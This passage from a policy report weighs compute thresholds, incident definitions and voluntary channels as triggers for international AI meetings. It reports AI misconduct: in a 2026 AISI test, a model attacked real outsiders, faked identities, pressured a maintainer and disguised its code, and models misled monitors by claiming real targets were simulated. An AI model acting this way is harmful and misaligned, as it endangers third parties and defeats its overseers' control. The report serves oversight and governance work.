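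The two versions of the MIRI draft also differ on what happens if officials do nothing. Under the version above, a run cannot start without approval. *Article IV*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for the ban, counts 30 days of silence as approval unless the agency says it needs longer. A convening trigger needs a similar default, so the treaty should state whether the developer may go ahead if the parties fail to meet in time.

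Finke considers when such limits should end. The arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed had rules for expiry or withdrawal, but no test for when to lift their limits. He recommends that an agreement to cap training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time a country outside the agreement might need to build a rival data centre.

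An expiry date would also be useful for a duty to meet, because it would remove an outdated threshold that the parties could not agree to change.

### Thresholds already in law

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. As of July 2026, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold (WilmerHale).

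The provider can contest the classification, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Crossing the threshold therefore puts the burden of argument on the company without settling how dangerous the model is. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's abilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it.

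The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, but it also considers what the model can do. Its guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is outside the rules because it can do only one kind of task. A treaty would need a similar exclusion, or training a large weather model might oblige the parties to meet.

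California's SB 53 sets a training-compute threshold ten times higher than the one in the EU's presumption. The copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of such models must publish a report on each model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also have a safety framework.

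The Californian definition suits early warning better than the European one. It covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. A treaty that copied the European wording might give the parties no notice of the most capable models until companies released them.

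| Line (FLOP) | Where it appears | What crossing it sets off | Who decides | Time to reach it on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI draft | Advance report and approval | US and Chinese inspectors | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI draft | Ban | Executive Council can change the line | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | European Commission | 3 days |
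| 10<sup>26</sup> | SB 53 | Public reports and incident reporting | California's legislature sets the line | 29 days |
| Not given | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes | – |

Although none of these thresholds obliges governments to meet, they already require large developers to track how much computation they use in training, so a treaty that used the same definitions would add little work.

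### Why a fixed line catches less each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research includes an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

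This also weakens the physical evidence. After four years, a developer could train an equally capable model in 29 days with about 1,200 of today's chips instead of 100,000. Scher et al. are unsure whether intelligence services could find a site of that size. A government that relied on satellite images would therefore stop being able to detect the training of a model with a given ability at about the same time as that training fell below the threshold.

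As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. This is a serious problem for a ban, which has to stop everyone. It matters less for a duty to meet, because developers at the frontier tend to use both the better methods and more compute. The first model to acquire a dangerous ability will probably still come from one of the largest runs, which would exceed the size threshold and trigger a meeting. The trigger would miss companies that later reproduced that ability with fewer chips, so the parties would need to use the first meeting to prepare for them.

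### Abilities that the count leaves out

Developers can make a model more capable after its main training run by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. SB 53 counts the compute used for this towards its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. When a smaller model is derived from a larger one, the compute behind the larger one is also taken into account under EU rules, so a developer cannot avoid the rules just by compressing its model.

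Changes that another company makes to a model are harder to count. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company could add 30% to the compute used to train a large model without becoming its provider. A treaty could close this gap by requiring all the compute used to train and modify a model to be counted together, whoever supplied it.

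A bigger gap is that the trigger would miss gains from longer reasoning. Many current models answer hard questions better when they can work on them for longer, which uses more compute but doesn't change the model. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so extra reasoning would not count. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, let the model reason ten times longer on each problem, and stay below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

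Scher and colleagues accept that the shift towards reasoning models could undermine their approach. Counting the compute a model uses in deployment as well would not solve the problem, since the total would then depend on how many customers it had. A popular homework assistant might oblige the parties to meet while a little-used hacking tool did not. No way of counting compute deals well with models that improve without further training, so a treaty that relied on compute would need another trigger for them.

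### Runs spread over several sites

A developer can also divide a run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would have the 100,000 chips in the example above, though slower links between sites would probably make the run take longer than 29 days. Inspectors who looked only for giant data centres could miss such a run.

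They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards and then accounting for the time each one is in use. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above, and 100,000 chips provide 72 million in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify what the chips were doing for 90% of that time, the other 7.2 million chip-hours would allow a secret run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The inspectors could therefore rule out a run above California's line that month, but not one above the EU's. Over ten months, the unverified time would be enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

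Inspectors could narrow the gap by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, since training needs much faster links than answering users' questions does. Governments could start physical inspections now, but Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods in their report to need years of development.

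These difficulties arise only if somebody wants to hide a run. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few big data centres if nobody restricts them, and to become secret and scattered if an agreement prohibits them. A duty to meet is much closer to the unrestricted case. Few companies would accept a slower, more expensive run just to spare their government a meeting, so a trigger for meetings could work with weaker verification than a ban would need. A military project might still stay secret, because its sponsors would want to hide its existence.

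### How often the parties would meet

The number of models above a compute threshold depends heavily on where the threshold is set. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. If they had appeared evenly over the previous four years, a trigger at that level would have required a meeting every two to four weeks. The pace was probably faster by the end, since large runs had become more common.

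The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP also became outdated quickly. Lawmakers meant it to capture the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, said that the models with systemic risk came from "a handful of companies". Seven months later, WilmerHale reported that a "significant number" of providers worldwide had passed the threshold.

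There is no reliable public count of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, partly because many developers keep their figures secret. But if eight developers each carried out two such runs a year, the parties would have to meet 16 times a year, or about every 23 days. One run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, so the next meeting could take place before the run discussed at the last one had finished.

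A threshold set relative to the largest known run would produce far fewer meetings. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If the parties met only when a planned run was ten times larger than the largest one they had already discussed, they would meet every 17 to 20 months at that rate of growth.

| Event that obliges the parties to meet | Assumption | Average time between meetings |
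|---|---|---|
| Any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 50 to 100 runs spread evenly over four years | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Any run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Eight developers, two runs each per year | 23 days |
| A run 3 times the largest already discussed | Largest run grows four- to fivefold a year | 8 to 10 months |
| A run 10 times the largest already discussed | Largest run grows four- to fivefold a year | 17 to 20 months |

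Under the relative rule, steady growth still triggers a meeting eventually. However, the parties would need to know the size of the largest run, which would require every developer to report honestly. The rule also would not trigger a meeting when a second country or company reached a scale the parties had already discussed, even if they were more worried about that developer than the first.

### Moving the line, or using it as a filter

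Most proposals allow the compute threshold to change. Scholefield and colleagues mention a suggestion that governments revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The European Commission must amend the EU's thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria.

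The parties would first have to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. They would need to lower it threefold a year as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model with a given level of ability, or raise it four- to fivefold a year as developers spend more if they want to catch only the frontier. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the falling threshold would reach about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and the rising one about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, nearly 200 times higher. If the treaty only required officials to keep the threshold "up to date", each government could argue for the direction that spared its own companies.

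A rising threshold makes more sense for a duty to meet, because new dangers are most likely to appear at the frontier and a falling threshold would trigger more meetings every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to recalibrate a threshold when developers reach the same performance with less compute. This method would suit a falling threshold, which governments could keep for a lighter duty, such as notification.

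The other reply is to use compute only as an "initial filter", as Scholefield and colleagues call it. A developer whose training run crossed the threshold would have to notify its government and have the model tested, and the parties would meet only if the results were worrying. This would remove most of the unnecessary meetings, but it would lose some of the early notice that makes compute attractive. Evaluators could recover some of that notice by testing the model during training, as both draft treaties allow.

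A treaty could also combine the two by requiring notification and testing for every run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a meeting before any planned run ten times larger than any the parties had discussed. On the assumptions above, the parties would receive about 16 notifications a year and meet about twice every three years because of size alone. These rules would still miss a small model with an unexpected ability, and a model whose abilities came mostly from longer reasoning.

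## The case for triggering a meeting on serious incidents and near-misses

A compute threshold would miss a small model with an unexpected ability, but people may notice if that model does something dangerous. An incident has already happened, so the parties to a treaty would not have to agree beforehand on which test scores predict danger or how much training compute is too much. They could meet because a hospital had lost power or a model had attacked a company, and then argue about what to do next.

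Governments also respond to incidents. In 2010 a single large sell order on the US stock market interacted with automated trading programs and briefly wiped out nearly a trillion dollars within fifteen minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In January 2026 people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) discuss both cases in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* and propose rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response.

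A trigger based on harm covers dangers that the treaty doesn't list. Suppose the parties must meet whenever an AI system contributes to ten or more deaths. That rule applies whether the cause is a weapon, a faulty medical device or something the drafters never imagined. Its weakness is that it doesn't require a meeting until ten people have died, which is the reason to count near-misses as well.

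### What the law already counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 require both a particular cause and a particular harm. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run it, counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The only kind that requires no harm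 is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

As enacted in 2024, Article 73 of the EU Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. General-purpose models with systemic risk fall under Article 55, which requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code accept deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for serious security breaches such as stolen weights. SB 53, as signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

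A treaty could use these reports to trigger meetings, but the time allowed for reporting would delay them. In the cyber example, governments had 2 days to notify the other parties, and delegates had 14 days to assemble. If a developer reported an incident on the fifteenth day, the parties might not meet until 31 days after the developer discovered it.

| Event | Serious incident under the EU AI Act? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
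|---|---|---|
| One person dies because an AI system fails | Yes | Only if the cause was loss of control or stolen weights |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no known harm | No | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, but nobody is hurt | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to evade its controls | Only if one of the four outcomes follows | Yes, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
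| An engineer blocks a command that would have cut off a hospital's power | No | No |

Lawmakers wrote these definitions mainly to make companies report harm. The definitions work less well as triggers for a meeting, because three of the five events in the table qualify under neither law, and any of those three could be the last warning before a disaster.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues drew their criteria from the two laws, the EU code, and incident rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They considered 27 criteria and kept eight. They dropped intent, for example, because investigators can rarely tell in the first hours whether anyone acted deliberately. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

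An assessor answers the questions in order until one answer settles the case. "Escalate" means the incident calls for an international response, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

| Step | Question | Answer that settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | No: discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | No: discard |
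| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | Yes: escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | None, but the assessor treats related incidents as one |
| 5 | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
| 6 | Does stopping or answering its spread require international coordination? | Yes: escalate, or alert in milder cases |
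| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Yes: escalate |
| 8 | Has a near-miss revealed a danger that other systems may share? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

At the first step, the assessor also records how confident they are that AI was a cause. If the evidence is weak or contested, the case stays open while investigators gather more. This is stricter than waiting for proof, which is sensible for a treaty because a developer or government could otherwise delay a meeting just by disputing the cause.

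In the fourth step, the assessor must look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The search goes back about 30 days for incidents that share a technical component, such as a model or dataset, and about 60 days for incidents that involve similar uses or groups of users. It goes back about 90 days when different models behave in the same way, because such patterns take longer to notice. The assessor then adds up the harm from all the related incidents before judging how severe it is.

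At the sixth step, the assessor considers the spread of harm separately from its severity. Any incident with confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions is escalated. If harm is still spreading across borders, the assessor escalates when the harm is irreversible or another country must act to contain it, and otherwise issues an alert.

The assessor judges whether harm is irreversible by asking, in turn, whether anyone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state, and repair the damage to society. Each answer gets a value, *D*, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). For example, someone might completely contain a system (a *D* of about 0 for halting the process) but permanently lose control of it (a *D* of 1 for regaining control).

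Nobody knows the true values at the start, so Gomez and colleagues have assessors use the worst value that fits the early evidence. They rely on a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that keeping options open until better information arrives has value when damage may be permanent and its consequences are uncertain. This supports calling a meeting before all the facts are known, since delegates may not be able to undo what happens while they wait.

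### Three events that would not wait for harm

The third step bypasses the questions about harm altogether. Gomez and colleagues would escalate as soon as any of the following happens:

- An AI system gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
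- A developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of AI agents.

The argument for meeting after serious incidents and near-misses is based on three features these events share. They leave little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen model weights are the clearest case. The developer may see the files leave its network, but it cannot see what the thieves do with them. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it results in death or injury, which the developer may never hear about.

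These events are good candidates for triggering a meeting because they are rare and serious, and because delegates could take useful action when they met. After a theft of model weights, for instance, they could ask computing companies in every member state to look for the stolen model. Negotiators would still have to define "expert-level" help and a "significant" increase in risk, both of which would be harder to define than theft.

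### Ten cases and the judgements behind them

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents and on variations of each. They escalated five, issued an alert for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | A severe incident in which AI's role was clear |
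| Grok produced sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental illness | Escalate | Harm across borders, including deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news and videos | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network seeded the internet with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |
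| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near-miss |
| An autonomous agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard that other agents may share |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
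| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The Moltbook case shows the near-miss criterion working well. Security researchers got into the platform's database in under three minutes, and the company secured it within hours of their report. The actual harm was low, but criminals with the same access could have impersonated AI agents that had permission to spend money.

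The autonomous agent is a harder case. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to open-source software, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". Gomez and colleagues did not classify this as loss of control because the agent had stayed within the environment where it was running and its developer could still intervene. They rated the harm at level 2 or 3 because it affected one person, and issued an alert because similar agents might retaliate against people on a larger scale.

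But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The criterion is met if the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and it is hard to see who could have confirmed it. A strict reader would therefore have escalated. Still, an international response to one hostile blog post seems excessive, so an alert may have been the right outcome even though the reason for it was weak.

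The test contains two other inconsistencies. Gomez and colleagues say their framework excludes no field of use, yet they discarded the Israeli case because it was military. They estimate that it would have scored 5 for severity, the highest in the set, and suggest that such cases should at least go to another body. They also give two explanations for escalating the Grok case. In one passage they attribute the decision to the combined severity of the images, while in another they say the severity never reached level 4 and attribute the decision to spread across borders. Rival governments will also apply the criteria in different ways, since even the people who designed them did.

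The results also cannot predict how often the parties would meet. The researchers assessed only ten incidents, chosen to cover different kinds of risk and to find weak points, so the share they escalated (half) is a poor guide to AI incidents in general. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and recommend exercises in which governments and developers apply the criteria together.

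### Rules that miss what they were written to catch

The test's more useful result is an explanation of why existing rules miss dangerous incidents. Gomez and colleagues named three design faults in April 2026 and added a fourth in a later version of the paper. One is that the rules require confirmed harm, which delays reports of stolen weights. Another is that they assess incidents one at a time. A single fake image of a stranger might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them across a platform could rate 4 or 5.

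EU rules for banks and other financial firms show that regulators can cover both large single incidents and series of smaller, related ones. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a firm classifies a computer failure as major by criteria such as whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches two or more member states or costs more than €100,000. Firms must also combine failures that occur within six months and share a root cause. If a faulty AI model locked 60,000 customers out of their accounts in March and another 70,000 in April, the bank would count 130,000 clients and pass the client threshold. SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold, by contrast, applies to a single incident.

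Some legal definitions are also hard to apply quickly. An engineer who discovers a problem at night can count the affected customers, but probably cannot say whether it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) suggests that officials work through real incidents beforehand to find such definitions and choose measurable substitutes. In a treaty, the substitute might be the number of people an AI system wrongly denied a benefit or a visa.

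Numerical thresholds give more weight to harm that is easy to count. The severity scale in the test worked for deaths and financial losses but hardly at all for psychological distress or humiliation. It also took no account of who suffered, so the Grok images of children got the same rating as those of adults. A treaty that copied the DORA approach without better scales could oblige governments to meet about a banking failure but not about the abuse of children.

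### Harms with no beginning or end

Gomez and colleagues later added another fault, which concerns ongoing harm, or what they call a standing condition. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Researchers who studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude found severe signs of "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Milder signs appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70, and moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

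Such an incident does not start on a particular day. Treating the continuing harm as a trigger would keep the parties in permanent session, but if it were excluded, they might never discuss it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

Suppose the parties accepted OpenAI's 0.07% as a baseline and agreed to act if the rate passed 0.1%. With about 700 million users, the number those figures imply, the threshold would be 700,000 people. The parties would have to decide whether the rate or the number of people mattered, because if ChatGPT doubled its users and the rate stayed the same, about a million people would show these signs without the rate passing the threshold.

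The parties would also need to measure increases against a fixed baseline. Suppose they had to meet only when the rate rose by 20% in a quarter, and it rose by 5% every quarter. The rate would double in less than four years without ever obliging them to meet. A trend rule for AI capabilities has the same weakness.

Neither kind of rule is possible yet. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things in different ways and publish only occasional studies, but a treaty would need continuous figures. Governments could set tolerances only after developers had agreed on categories and begun monitoring them regularly. Even then, a scheduled conference would usually be soon enough to discuss a rate that changes over months, so standing harms are a better reason for regular reporting than for extraordinary sessions.

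### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

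In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Separately, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

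The maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. AISI had deliberately left the internet open to the models, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but in October AISI (2026) called the episode "a serious incident". It warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempts from succeeding.

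Follow-up experiments suggest that more than one model behaves this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the attack in simulation at AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued to attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

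### One incident, three possible outcomes

The incident is a good test of the criteria because the facts are public and no one was hurt. The application below is original to this report, since the ten cases in Gomez and colleagues' work all predate the incident.

The incident would probably not have been reportable under either law. It caused no death, injury or damage, so it was not a serious incident under the EU definition. SB 53 covers deception without harm only when a model deceives its developer, but Mythos 5 directed its deception at the maintainer and other outsiders. Other governments learned of the incident because AISI chose to publish it on 4 August, a week after finding it.

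Under the eight criteria, AI was clearly a cause, and no exclusion applies. Nobody received help with a weapon or stole a model's weights, so the outcome depends first on whether there was a loss of control. AISI shut the models down within an hour of the alert, which suggests there was no such loss. The EU code's definition leads to the same answer, because it requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

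The answer changes if the test is only that operators cannot promptly stop or correct the system. Whether AISI was prompt depends on the starting point. It acted promptly after the alert, but three days after the first unauthorised action, because it had not known about the problem sooner. The word "correct" also matters, since the simulated model sometimes ignored a clear instruction not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that operators would normally put such an instruction in the task itself, not in a summary of earlier work.

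If the assessor decides that control was never lost, they next ask whether the incident belongs to a pattern, which it probably does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also links its incident to cases involving OpenAI and Meta. One of Anthropic's four tests took place in January, well outside the 90-day window, so the assessor would have to decide whether the window runs from an incident or from its discovery. But a pattern leads to escalation at the fifth step only if the combined harm is severe, and AISI's case adds none. The case therefore reaches the last step, with no confirmed harm, nothing still spreading and no sign of irreversible damage.

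Whether the case in the AISI report would trigger an alert depends on what counts as a near-miss. Gomez and colleagues require that the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5. The AISI report does not estimate how many people would have run the malicious code if the maintainer had accepted it. The damage could have been severe in a library that thousands of companies used, but it might have been trivial in a hobby project. An assessor who expected severe damage would issue an alert, because the experiments show that other developers' models share the problem, while an assessor who did not would discard the case.

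| Reading of the July 2026 incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Loss of control begins with the first unauthorised action, and three days is not prompt | Escalate |
| AISI kept control, and the malicious code could have caused severe harm | Alert |
| AISI kept control, and the malicious code would have caused only limited harm | Discard |

An alert seems the best reading of the current criteria. A treaty, though, should count loss of control from the system's first unauthorised action, because an operator that isn't watching a system doesn't meaningfully control it. To avoid meetings over brief lapses, the drafters could require a meeting only if the system acted against outsiders and nobody stopped it for 24 hours. The July incident would then have obliged the parties to meet if any single agent had kept up such activity for a day, which investigators could establish from the logs.

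The definition of a near-miss also needs to avoid guesses about what might have happened. It could instead depend on what prevented the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that harm averted by a working safeguard differs from harm averted by luck, but they do not say how to classify either. A treaty could count any deliberate attack by an AI system on outsiders as a near-miss if no technical barrier blocked it. The July incident would qualify because a person stopped it.

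### Whether near-misses come early enough

If an incident trigger requires deaths or financial losses, critics can rightly say that it obliges governments to meet after the damage is done. But a near-miss can also serve as a warning, as the July incident did without any known harm. AISI learned from it what to look for in the next system, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before the model's public release. On 28 September, two months after the incident, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

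Aviation and the chemical industry have mandatory rules for dealing with hazards before an accident happens, and banks use records of near-misses to plan for larger losses. But in AI, neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires companies to report near-misses as separate events. The EU code mentions them only as part of other duties.

But an early near-miss is useful only if somebody notices it. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, when it was gathering records for an outside evaluator and came across tests that an earlier search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Monitoring may also become less reliable. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that its real targets were part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead automated monitors into treating an attack as acceptable.

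Some dangers may give no warning. The first attempt to steal a model's weights could succeed, and the first engineered pathogen could spread. In those cases, a trigger for near-misses cannot replace the triggers for capability or for help with weapons.

A strict rule might also discourage reporting. If every near-miss obliged the parties to meet, a company that reported one would trigger an international meeting, and its government might prefer not to be told. A lighter rule would require notification of each near-miss but a meeting only after a series of them. For example, the parties might have to meet when three organisations reported similar near-misses within 90 days.

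In the summer of 2026 that would have happened quickly. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, AISI published its own on 4 August, and the press reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company. If governments had confirmed the Meta case that day, taken 2 days to notify one another and 14 to assemble, the parties would have met by 21 August, more than five weeks before AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra.

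## The case for notice and case-by-case judgement instead of fixed triggers

The governments that matter most might refuse to sign a treaty, however well negotiators write its triggers for test results, training runs and incidents. Some researchers would therefore begin with a smaller arrangement, in which governments talk regularly, warn one another when something serious happens, and decide each time whether to meet. The United States and China moved in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents.

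### Why rivals may refuse a formula

A government that accepts a fixed trigger for meetings gives up some control over when it must discuss its most sensitive technology with a rival. The burden would also be uneven. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, calls the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and if he is right, American models will usually be the first to cross any threshold for capability or compute. American officials would have to keep explaining their newest systems while Chinese officials mostly listened. A voluntary arrangement lets each side choose what to disclose.

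President Trump's views make a formula harder still to negotiate. When he agreed to the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also resisted calls to slow AI development because he says it would help China catch up. A president with these views can accept a channel for warnings, but he is much less likely to accept a rule that sends his officials to a meeting whenever an American company trains a large enough model.

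Chinese officials talk more readily about common rules. President Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). But Wang did not propose any event that would oblige governments to meet, so China's general support for rules does not yet extend to a trigger.

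Governments can also agree on a modest arrangement quickly. The United States announced its proposal for an incident channel on 20 September, and by 26 September both governments had announced a deal. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and is still not in force. The comparison favors the channel, because the two governments had been preparing for talks since May and neither promised much. Still, governments can improve an arrangement that already exists, which they can't do with a treaty that nobody ratifies.

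The other argument is that regular contact may be more useful than any threshold. Suppose a Chinese power company finds an AI agent built by an American developer inside its network. It could be an attack, a criminal's work or a test that has gone wrong. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. A Chinese official who speaks to an American counterpart every month can ask which it is, and has some basis for judging the answer. A trigger could also bring the two officials together, but if they had never spoken before, the Chinese official would have less basis for judging the answer.

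*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) is based on this idea. Such a habit does not require the two sides to like each other. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years, and Edelman, speaking in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says they rest on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust.

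### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

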